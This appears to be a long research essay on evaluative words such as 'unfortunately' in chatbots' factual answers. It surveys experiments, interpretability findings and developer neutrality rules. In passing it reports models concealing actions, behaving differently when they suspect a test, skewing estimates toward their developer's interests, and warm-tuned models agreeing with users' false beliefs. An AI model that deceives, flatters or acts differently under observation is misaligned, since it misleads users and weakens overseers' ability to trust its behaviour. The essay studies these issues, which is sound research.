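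Peiris proposes a better test, using episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with features that a separate program extracts from the model's activity without starting from a list of emotions. If the features for concealment are active while the emotion vectors are not, the emotion vectors fail to capture something that matters for behaviour.

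The disposition view requires only a state that affects both the word and the model's other behaviour, so the state need not be an emotion. But the word then shows less about the model. A state that represents "this plan has failed" could produce "Unfortunately, the library closes on Sundays" even if the model has no opinion on whether libraries should open on Sundays.

### From stories to factual prose

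A vector extracted from stories may also mean something different in an encyclopedic answer. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion directions work across different kinds of text. They extracted eight directions from short texts labelled with emotions, removed those directions from the activity of two small Qwen models and measured how well the models still classified sentiment. On tweets, accuracy fell by 1.1–2.4 percentage points more than when they removed random directions to the same extent. On film reviews, the extra loss was at most 0.7 points and could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues caution that the samples also differed in other ways, so the kind of text may not explain the different results.

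Their work also shows why steering experiments need a comparison with random directions. Their direction for positive versus negative emotion had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions before they removed patterns common in neutral text, and more effect afterwards. Venkatesh reports no such comparison.

Sofroniew and colleagues got similar results when they extracted the vectors from dialogues, so the vectors aren't specific to stories. Hollowell found that each of Gemma's vectors was at least one standard deviation more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. But a patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most activated both "desperate" and "surprised". For 53% of the vectors, compared with 66% of random directions, the single most activating token in ordinary text was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. A high reading on one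 word of a factual answer is therefore weak evidence of emotion.

The vectors for "troubled", "upset" and "unhappy" were among those that stood out least from ordinary text. These emotions are closer than terror or grief to the mild regret of "unfortunately", so a study of leakage may have to rely on some of the weakest vectors.

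## Tests that could tell the three views apart

A chatbot that writes "Unfortunately, interest rates fell" may be repeating a common phrase, using a tone that raters rewarded, or expressing a state that represents the fall as bad. A single answer can't show which, but a researcher can change one thing, keep the fact the same, and see whether the word changes. The three views lead to different predictions about the result.

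| What changes | Copied habit | Rewarded wording | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's interests | The word matches what people write to such readers, in base and chat versions alike | The word sides with the reader, mainly in the chat version | The verdict stays the same, unless the state represents the reader's loss |
| The genre requested | The rate rises and falls as it does in human writing | The word also appears in genres where people avoid it | The rate may change, but the same facts count as bad |
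| The training stage | The base model already uses the word about as often | The rate changes during preference training | The word and related behaviour change together |
| The prompt language | Rates follow each language's customs | Preference training moves the rate in the same direction in most languages | The same facts count as bad in every language |
| An internal vector | Steering towards another genre changes the word, and steering towards "bad" does little | Steering towards sympathy changes the word but not the choice of facts | Steering towards "bad" changes both the word and the choice of facts |

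The training-stage test is probably the easiest to run, since it needs only an open model whose developer has published a version from each stage. A researcher can calculate the log-ratio for "Unfortunately" separately for instruction tuning and preference training. If the whole increase came during instruction tuning, the rewarded-wording view would be wrong about that model, even if the chat version used the word far more than the base version.

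The language test needs facts that matter equally to speakers of each language. The extinction of a frog species is a better subject than the result of a World Cup final, which is good news in one country and bad news in another. In Amayuelas and colleagues' study of political slant, the language of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model, which is slight evidence against the view that verdicts are fixed.

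In the vector test, finding a vector that makes "unfortunately" more likely doesn't favour any of the three views, because under all of them something inside the model causes the word. To support the disposition view, the vector must also change the model's other behaviour, and do so more than random directions of the same strength.

### One rate cut and three readers

A cut in interest rates helps borrowers and hurts savers, so it is a good case for varying the user's interests. Suppose a researcher gives a chat model the sentence "The central bank cut its main rate from 3% to 2.75% in May" and asks what happened to interest rates. One version of the prompt begins "I have a variable-rate mortgage", another begins "I live off my savings", and a third says nothing about the user. The researcher collects 200 answers to each version, each in a new conversation.

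Annotators then mark whether each answer calls the cut good, bad or neither. They count "good news for borrowers" as neither, because it names the people affected. The table shows four possible results, using invented counts.

| Invented result | Borrower: good / bad | Saver: good / bad | Unnamed reader: good / bad | Reader part | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with the reader | 32 / 4 | 4 / 34 | 4 / 4 | 14.5 | −0.5 |
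| One verdict for everyone | 4 / 28 | 4 / 30 | 3 / 29 | 0.5 | −12.5 |
| Regret for savers only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 33 | 4 / 5 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| A mixture | 12 / 14 | 2 / 40 | 4 / 22 | 9 | −10 |

The last two columns separate the evaluation that depends on the reader from the evaluation that doesn't. Let $v$ be the percentage of answers that call the cut good minus the percentage that call it bad. In the top row, $v$ is +14 for the borrower and −15 for the saver. Then:

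$$\text{reader part} = \frac{v_{\text{borrower}} - v_{\text{saver}}}{2}, \qquad \text{fixed part} = \frac{v_{\text{borrower}} + v_{\text{saver}}}{2}$$

If the model's evaluative words match the reader's interests, it isn't applying one fixed judgment to rate cuts. That result fits the rewarded-wording view, but the model could also have copied the habit from human financial advisers, who tell savers that rates have "unfortunately" fallen. To check, the researcher can give the base model the same prompts in a question-and-answer format. If the base model calls the cut bad in answers to 31 savers and 5 borrowers, the habit existed before later training. If it does so in answers to 6 savers and 5 borrowers, later training added the habit, and testing a version saved between the later training stages would show whether preference training was responsible.

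If the model gave every reader the same verdict, that would count against sympathy as the cause, but copying and a disposition would both remain possible. Rewording the news could help separate those two. "The central bank made borrowing cheaper in May" describes much the same event without "cut", a word that often accompanies bad news. If the count of "bad" for the unnamed reader dropped from 29 to about 4, the model was probably reacting to the wording. If it stayed near 29, that would support the disposition view.

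Regret for savers only is the most ambiguous result. It could arise because raters like an apology with bad news, because people use "unfortunately" more readily than "fortunately", or because the model represents the saver's loss internally. If the fixed part of −7.5 were a real verdict, it should also appear when the model knows nothing about the user, but $v$ for the unnamed reader is only −0.5. In the mixture, $v$ for the unnamed reader is −9, close to the fixed part of −10, so the model seems to have both a verdict of its own and some sympathy. At least two of the three views would then be partly right.

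If answers that say "unfortunately" also mention savers' losses more often, that isn't good evidence of a state that shapes both the word and the choice of facts. Suppose 20 of the 29 answers that call the cut bad mention those losses, compared with 60 of the other 171. If the model answers without reasoning first, its internal activity before the first word is the same in all 200 runs. Chance decides which of them open with "Unfortunately", and the model then mentions losses because they fit what it has already written.

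A better test would compare different facts. For each of, say, 40 economic events, the researcher would measure how often the model volunteers "unfortunately" in one set of conversations. In another set, the model would have to pick two consequences from a balanced list and report them without evaluative words. If it picked more losses for the events where it says "unfortunately" more often, something about the events must be causing both. Copying could still explain that, since journalists may also write about losses when they report those events. If subtracting an emotion vector made the word rarer and the selected facts more balanced, the disposition view would have fairly strong support.

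With real models, 200 answers per reader might be far too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers per reader. For rates of 17% and 2%, as in the top row, that is about 56. For rates of 2% and 1%, it is about 2,300. With an open model, the researcher can avoid some of this work by reading off the probability of "Unfortunately" as the first word, though this misses a "sadly" later in the answer.

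A similar experiment on probabilities shows why the choice of readers matters. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes tests in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when users mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Investors in all three companies would presumably like to hear that the bubble is safe, so a general habit of pleasing the reader doesn't explain the difference. Evans thinks this suggests that a model's apparent loyalties can bias its answers. The tests looked at probability estimates rather than adverbs, but a reader-swap experiment could use the same kind of control, for example by comparing savers at different banks.

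### Evaluations without a common scale

The disposition view also requires a model's evaluations to be reasonably consistent, but an early study found that they weren't. In *Spread and (Mis)use of Evaluative Expressions*, Langner and Klabunde (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 statistics from 50 NBA basketball games and asked for summaries with evaluative adverbs and judgemental language, so none of the resulting evaluation was leakage.

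GPT-4 described one team's 15 turnovers as "superior control", although its opponents had only 11. It called another team's 16 turnovers "excessive", although the opponents had 18. It wrote that a player who made 50% of his shots had "struggled", though he averaged 40%, and called one team's 44% "commendable". GPT-3.5 produced only six evaluative adverbs, too few to judge.

The words weren't random, however. Of GPT-4's 88 adverbs about winning teams and their players, 83 were positive, and of its 66 about losing teams and their players, 53 were negative. So an adverb that seemed to judge a statistic often reflected who had won. Sports reporters also tend to praise winners, which would fit the copied-habit view, but the human summaries contained too few adverbs to test this. (Langner and Klabunde mention 12 in their text and list 25 in a table.)

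They also checked whether each adverb suited the number it described. For example, a positive adverb passed if the number was above average. When numbers were compared with the game's average, 77% of GPT-4's adverbs about players passed, as did all 21 in the human summaries. Only 47% of GPT-4's adverbs about teams passed. None of the team adverbs passed a stricter test, which required the number to be more than one standard deviation from the game's average.

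That last result is probably an artefact. A game has only two teams, so if they score $a$ and $b$ points, with $a$ the higher, the average plus one standard deviation is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} = a$$

The winners can at most equal this threshold, however well they play. The four team adverbs in the human summaries also failed the test.

This evidence is now mostly of historical interest. Some of the errors were failures to compare two numbers, which current models do much better, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with them. A repeat could show whether better arithmetic also makes the evaluations consistent, or whether models still choose the adverb for a player based on the final score.

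### Stated values and actual choices

Newer studies test consistency by comparing what models say they value with what they choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Gap* for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They measured stated preferences by asking the models to compare the values in pairs, and revealed preferences by giving them 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favoured different values. They then ranked the values both ways for each model and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

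The result depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, but still had to pick a side in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. For a ranking of 16 values, this means that the typical gap between a value's two positions shrank from about 5.8 places to 3.6. (With unrelated rankings, it would be about 6.5.)

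Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to weak preferences. If a model barely favours privacy over creativity, forcing it to choose adds noise to the ranking, and a neutral option removes that noise. The models chose the neutral option in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. When they could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models picked a side so rarely that there was little left to rank, so the drop doesn't show that their words and choices conflict.

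A factual answer is more like the version with a neutral option, since a model can always leave the evaluation out. Asking a model directly whether a rate cut is good or bad could therefore produce a verdict it would never give unprompted. A model that writes "unfortunately" about a rate cut in 2% of answers stays neutral in the other 98%, so the word is weak evidence of how the model ranks the interests of savers and borrowers.

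Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. So telling a chatbot what it values may not do much to make its wording match those values.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four small models on individual decisions, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options and named the attribute that mattered most. In one theme, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

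From 400 training problems per theme, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If $d_f$ is option A's lead on attribute $f$, the probability $p$ of choosing A follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and $\beta_0$ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is one level better on safety, and they are otherwise equal, the sum is 0.4. The model should then choose A about 60% of the time, and efficacy should affect the choice most.

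On new problems, these weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. But the attribute that a model named matched the calculated driver, the attribute that best supports the predicted choice, in only 61.0% of cases. The method itself causes part of this mismatch, because when the prediction is wrong, a sensible reason for the actual choice can't match the driver. Wrong predictions made up 19.6% of cases, which could account for about half of the mismatches. In many of the others, the driver was only slightly ahead of another attribute. When it was clearly ahead, disagreement fell to 11%.

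Freedman and Toni then examined 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one calculated to best explain its choice. Removing information about the calculated attribute changed the choice in 59% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The calculation was therefore the better guide to what mattered, though the model's own explanation had some value.

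This is good evidence that models can have stable tendencies and still describe them poorly. Asking a chatbot why it wrote "unfortunately" is therefore a weak test. A better test would use the removal method. If an article mentions a rate cut, savers' losses and a looming recession, a researcher can delete one of these at a time and see which deletion makes the word disappear. If the word disappears only when the recession is deleted, it wasn't about savers. The models in the study made artificial choices from tables, though, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to word choice in ordinary prose.

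### Tendencies that hold only in some settings

A disposition should show across settings, but training can change a model's behaviour in one setting but not in others. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a developer trained a model to be neutral in chat answers about elections, a researcher who tested only such answers might conclude that it had no political leanings. The model could still write "sadly" about an election result when summarising a news article.

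Training can also have broad effects. Anthropic found in 2026 that training on documents about its principles for Claude, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in tests very unlike the training material. Training only on examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Whether the effects are narrow or broad, a study of leakage has to cover several settings, such as chat, summaries and search results. If a model uses negative words for rate cuts in chat but positive ones in summaries, it probably doesn't have a single disposition towards them.

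### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty is that current models often suspect they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a substantive choice that Mythos made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32–36%. Those audits are probably easier to recognise as tests than a question about interest rates, so suspicion may be much rarer with such questions. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

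For leakage, the likeliest effect is that a model becomes more careful. Suppose it uses an evaluative word in 5% of answers when it takes the question as genuine and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 40% of a researcher's prompts but only 5% of ordinary conversations, the researcher will measure a rate of 3.4% when the real one is 4.8%. (These numbers are invented.)

A false difference between readers could also appear if the model treats some prompts as tests. "I live off my savings. What happened to interest rates?" sounds a little more staged than the question alone. If the model treated 60% of the savers' prompts and 20% of the unnamed readers' prompts as tests, savers would get an evaluative word in 2.6% of answers and unnamed readers in 4.2%, even if the model did not otherwise adjust its wording to the reader.

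Reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps only partly. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it may also notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can try to suppress the suspicion directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work on a Claude Sonnet model in which simple steering was more effective for this kind of problem than complex methods. But steering may also change the model's tone, which is what a study of leakage is trying to measure.

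It is safer to count evaluative words in ordinary conversations as well, with the users' consent. These conversations can't replace the experiment, because people who mention their savings also differ from people who mention a mortgage in age, wealth and the questions they ask. But a researcher can combine the two methods by changing only the detail about the user in real messages, so that "we remortgaged in March" becomes "we sold the house in March and put the money in savings". The prompts then keep the typos and digressions of real messages. If the unedited messages, when rerun, produce about the same rate of evaluative words as the original conversations did, cues that the prompts were a test are unlikely to have affected the comparison much.

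## Whether factual answers should contain evaluative words

People can debate whether a chatbot should write "unfortunately" in a factual answer without knowing why it does so. A reader who supported a tax rise and is told "Unfortunately, the tax went up" gets an opinion they didn't ask for, whether the model copied the word, learned it from raters or has an internal state that produces it.

### The case for removing them

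The main objection to evaluative words is that they let a writer take a side without giving a reason. "Unfortunately, the tax went up" expresses much the same verdict as "The tax rise was a mistake, because it will reduce investment", but leaves out the claim about investment, which readers could check. Attributing the verdict, as in "Business groups called the rise a mistake", avoids the problem.

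The objection is stronger for a chatbot than for a single human writer. If a thousand librarians answered questions about a referendum, some might let slip regret and others relief. A model that leans one way leans that way in every conversation. Suppose a million people ask it about the result and 2% of the answers include "unfortunately". Then 20,000 people receive the same verdict from what looks like a reference source. (These numbers are invented, and how far one adverb moves a reader's opinion is unknown. Scale makes a slant widespread, but it may still be weak.)

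The exchange about "value-add" in the Cato Institute post illustrates the objection. The author argued that every regulation creates winners and losers, and that both "value-add" and the earlier "hollow out" favoured the winners. Claude conceded the point. It added that a mandate on mental-health coverage is usually defended on the grounds that the market for this coverage can unravel without one, but that this argument is contested and doesn't justify the label.

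Claude then proposed a rule for the rest of the work. It would describe a regulation by who must do what, who may no longer do what, who pays and who receives, and would attribute any evaluative term to a source or delete it. This is a good rule for loaded nouns, which an editor can't simply cut. It replaces "value-add" with a list of effects that both supporters and opponents of the mandate could accept.

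The rest of the exchange is less convincing. Claude attributed its vocabulary to the literature about health insurance, but it was explaining its own behaviour to a user who had already suggested a pattern. It also agreed that two terms with the same slant make a pattern, although they would match half the time if each were equally likely to favour either side. Its neutral version then called the mandate a "compelled purchase" for some people, which is closer to the opponents' vocabulary, so a model that corrects itself under pressure from one side may end up favouring that side.

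Wikipedia has applied similar rules for much longer. Under its neutrality policy, editors should not state opinions or seriously contested claims as facts, or facts as opinions. They should prefer nonjudgmental language and indicate how prominent opposing views are. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2024) gives the example of an editor who removed "unfortunately" from the sentence "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java". These rules suit an encyclopedia because people who disagree have to share one text. A chatbot also has to serve people of every opinion, but it answers one person at a time, and that person may have said what they hope for.

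### The case for keeping some

Bad news can mislead when a writer states it flatly. "The tumour has progressed" and "the lymph nodes are positive" both sound like good news to someone who doesn't know the terms. A writer can prevent this misreading by adding an evaluative word ("Unfortunately, the tumour has progressed") or by using plainer words ("The tumour has grown"), so the risk of misreading is at least as good a reason for plain wording as for the adverb. But plain wording doesn't acknowledge that the reader has just received terrible news, and some patients would find that hurtful.

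Sympathy can also become automatic. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly tied to what the situation needs. They suggest judging reassurance by whether it addresses the particulars of what the person disclosed. By that standard, "unfortunately" is appropriate in a reply to someone whose treatment has failed, but it is a tic if a model uses it whenever the answer is "no".

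An evaluative word can also show how a fact bears on the reader's goal. If a user asks whether they can still apply for a grant, "Unfortunately, the deadline was Friday" gives the answer in its first word. In a long comparison of phone contracts, "unfortunately, the cheapest one excludes roaming" highlights the detail that matters to a user who has mentioned a trip abroad. In both cases the model applies the user's standard for "unfortunate" rather than its own.

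Even academic prose contains many evaluative words. Ken Hyland, who compiled the list of stance markers used in the essay studies, has long argued that academic writers persuade readers partly by showing their attitude to what they report. In "Surprisingly, the lower dose worked better", the first word shows that the result goes against expectations, and deleting it would lose that information. A critic could reply that "Contrary to two earlier trials, the lower dose worked better" is more informative and easier to check. Academic papers also name their authors, so readers can look up who was surprised and what else they have written, which a chatbot's readers can't do.

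### A failed treatment, an extinction and a tax

These arguments are stronger for some subjects than for others. Suppose a user writes, "My mother's scan shows the drug hasn't worked. What do doctors usually try next?" An answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" takes no side in any dispute, and leaving it out could seem callous. But if a student asks which trials of the drug failed, "unfortunately" would add nothing to the list, and a failed trial isn't bad for everyone, since it spares later patients a useless drug.

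Few people would object to "Sadly, the frog died out in the 1980s", but "sadly" adds little, because readers who care about frogs will be sad without it. Allowing evaluative words wherever everyone agrees would also require the model to judge when everyone agrees. The Rocky Mountain locust, which devastated crops across the American West, died out in the early twentieth century. An ecologist may regret its loss, but the farmers of the time did not. If a model attached "sadly" to every extinction, many readers would disagree with it about the locust.

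The case for removing evaluative words is strongest for a tax change. "Unfortunately, the government raised the tax on second homes" takes a political side. Knowing that the user owns a second home doesn't fully solve this, because some owners support the tax. It is better to say "Your bill will go up by about £1,200 a year", which tells owners how the change affects them and lets them judge it. The same approach works for many other subjects. An answer that states who gains or loses, and by how much, rarely needs a word like "unfortunately".

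### Judging the question and the answer together

Whether an evaluative word is acceptable therefore depends partly on the question. In October 2026, Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI models from specialists' judgements, turned this idea into a procedure. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes neutrality as a property of a prompt and its response together.

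Goldfarb and colleagues first interviewed people from fields such as journalism, law, foreign policy and intelligence about real AI answers. The experts emphasised different things but tended to work in the same order. They decided what kind of response the prompt called for, looked at how the answer handled the prompt's assumptions, and only then judged its quality. The researchers turned this process into a flowchart, in which a rater classifies the prompt, applies the rules for that type, and decides whether the answer is approximately neutral. Each rule comes with examples that pass and fail, and with tests in which the rater removes or substitutes wording to see what changes. If an answer fails, the rater uses a second flowchart to decide whether it leans left or right in US politics.

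The procedure covers political news, and the paper doesn't discuss single adverbs. Applied to the sentence "Unfortunately, Parliament raised the tax", it would probably give these results:

| Prompt | Type | Is the sentence neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| "What happened to the tax in March?" | Factual | No, because nobody asked for a verdict |
| "Write a speech against the tax rise." | Directed | Yes, because the user asked for one side |
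| "Why does Parliament keep robbing homeowners?" | Loaded | No, because it goes along with the premise |
| "Should Parliament have raised the tax?" | Normative | No, if it steers the reader before giving both sides |

The rules count refusing a directed prompt as a failure of neutrality. An answer to a loaded prompt must correct the premise without overcorrecting. The rules also forbid presenting a question as nuanced to disguise a one-sided answer.

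Two experts independently applied the rules to about 160 prompt-answer pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83). That is good agreement for such a disputed concept, although the interval extends below the 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues set as their minimum. Agreement on which way an answer leaned was 0.65. An automated judge that followed the rules matched the experts' final verdicts with an F1 of 0.86.

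The paper shows that models without expert guidance are much worse at rating the quality of sources, but it makes no such comparison for neutrality. So it's unclear how much the flowchart improves on simply asking a current model to judge neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might set a different standard.

### Warmer models and factual errors

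*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) might seem to give another reason to remove evaluative words. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten responses, including GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Llama, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

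According to the abstract, error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher for the warm models than for the original ones. On plain questions, the average gap was smaller, at 7.4 points, and ranged from 4.9 for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees.

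The training changed the model's whole persona, adding empathy, informal language, inclusive pronouns and validation of the user all at once, so it is unclear which of these caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn from human conversation to avoid contradicting people they are being kind to. That would explain why a sad user with a false belief gets worse answers. The explanation doesn't apply to "Sadly, the frog died out in the 1980s", which neither flatters the user nor agrees with them.

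A single adverb could affect accuracy in another way, though this is speculative. If a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays and the model begins its answer with "Unfortunately", it will almost certainly go on to say that the museum is closed, even if it's open, because the word introduces bad news. A researcher could test this by forcing some answers to begin with "Unfortunately" and comparing their error rate with that of unforced answers.

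As a control, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. So a developer can probably make a model's tone much plainer without making the model less accurate.

### Rules from developers and governments

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules in the February 2025 version. It was a user-level rule, so users could ask for something else.

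In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

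The five values don't settle whether a model should write "unfortunately". Human agency, which includes helping people understand and choose for themselves, is a reason to let readers decide whether a tax is good or bad. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which is a reason to use the word when reporting that a treatment failed. Honesty is compatible with either choice, because the fact is true with or without the word.

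Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should be even-handed on political topics. By default, it should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and shouldn't volunteer opinions on contested political questions.

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires the language models that the US federal government buys to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. An evaluative adverb that a model picked up by accident in training would probably not break this rule, because nobody encoded it intentionally.

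Models also don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to audit 16 models against developers' own documents, with other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are now old, and neither score measures tone specifically.

Developers also change tone without changing their rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe five updates to its chat models' style between January and May 2026. One reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which are also evaluative. On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI also made one version of GPT-6 less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A count of evaluative words therefore needs the date and the exact version of the model, because the next update may make the count obsolete.

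### Removing the words by instruction

The simplest method is to tell the model not to use evaluative words unless the user asks for a judgement. But instructions don't always work, as shown by the attempts to stop the emotional tone of prompts from carrying over into answers. Most of the relevant evidence comes from asking models to neutralise Wikipedia text. That task differs from answering a question because somebody has already found the text that needs fixing.

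Detailed instructions seem to help little when the problem is a single loaded word. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to neutralise biased sentences, using either a minimal prompt or one with a definition of Wikipedia's policy and five examples. A classifier rated 91% of the English results as neutral with the longer prompt, one percentage point more than with the minimal one. The longer prompt brought the model's wording much closer to the human editors' versions, so its main benefit was to prevent unnecessary rewriting.

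Rules matter more in disputed cases. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4 on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had argued over, for instance because of an unattributed label like "militant organization". The model fixed 32.7% of them without any rules and 63.5% when given all the rules (more than a hundred) that the researchers had extracted from the policy. It fixed 68.2% when another step first selected the rules that applied to each sentence, but that further improvement amounts to only five sentences and could be due to chance.

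The rewrites also preserved less of the original content with the selected rules, scoring 4.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.70 without rules. One clear sentence of instruction is probably enough for "unfortunately" in a chatbot's answer, but loaded nouns are more like the disputed cases.

### Removing them by rewriting

A developer can also let the model answer freely and have a second program edit the answer. For adverbs, the program could just delete words on a list, but it would have to leave quotations alone. If a minister said that growth had "unfortunately" slowed, deleting the word would misreport the minister.

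Older language models sometimes mistook reported opinions for bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium to tell biased Wikipedia edits from neutral ones. Accuracy with the best prompt was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models relied heavily on conspicuous words. They did well when they pointed to words like "sadly", but they also flagged a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

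GPT-4 was better at rewriting edits already identified as biased. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were also removed by the editors. It changed about 14 words per edit, compared with the editors' four. In the simplest set-up, telling it to change only what was necessary raised the 37% to 47%, but it then removed fewer of the words that the editors had removed.

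Two of GPT-4's versions of the sentence about Java removed "unfortunately", but their extra changes made the factual claim vaguer. The original said one reason for the decline was that residents consider the language out of date. One version turned "especially because" into "possibly because". The other changed "rarely used" to "less commonly used" and replaced the reason with "changes in linguistic preferences". In another case, GPT-4 replaced "the noted photographer Mathew Brady" with a longer phrase that praised Brady just as much.

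Ordinary readers may not notice such losses. When 147 people compared the rewrites without knowing who had written them, they rated GPT-4's as more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' in about 70% of cases. They also found GPT-4's more fluent, which may have influenced their judgement. A developer who tests a rewriting tool only with user ratings could therefore end up with pleasant answers that contain fewer facts. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, but it is still worth checking that an edited answer keeps every factual claim from the original.

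### Removing them by training

Training is the most lasting method, since it changes the model's probabilities directly. Developers could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in the adverb, and tell them to prefer the version without it unless the user asked for a judgement or disclosed a personal stake. The formula for preference training gives the size of the penalty they would need. To cut the share of answers that open with "Unfortunately" from 5% to 0.5%, the log-odds must fall by

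$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} - \ln\frac{0.005}{0.995} \approx 2.35$$

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, answers with the word would have to score about 0.235 lower than the others, if training reached its optimum.

Penalizing one word may lead the model to switch to another, such as "regrettably", or to stop expressing sympathy to people whose treatment has failed. To avoid both problems, the training examples should include many forms of evaluation, along with cases where the sympathetic answer is preferred. They should also cover settings other than chat, since training on tone in chat may not carry over.

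### What deletion leaves in place

Suppose an answer reads, "Unfortunately, the council raised parking charges, and shops in the centre expect to lose customers." Without "unfortunately", the answer still mentions the shops but not the two new bus routes that the charges will pay for. None of the methods for removing words would add them, because finding them requires knowledge of the subject. For similar reasons, the corpus that Ashkinaze and colleagues used covers only biased language, which a model can correct without outside information. Wikipedia's requirement to indicate the prominence of opposing views is much harder to check.

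An answer without evaluative adverbs can still attribute views unevenly. In "Economists expect the charges to cut traffic, but shop owners claim that they will lose customers", the word "claim" makes the shop owners sound less credible. Goldfarb and colleagues include this kind of asymmetry among the failures their procedure is meant to catch.

Deleting an evaluative word can even make a slanted answer harder to recognise. Readers who see "unfortunately" can tell that the answer favours the shops, so they may wonder which facts are missing. Without the word, the same selection of facts looks like a neutral report.
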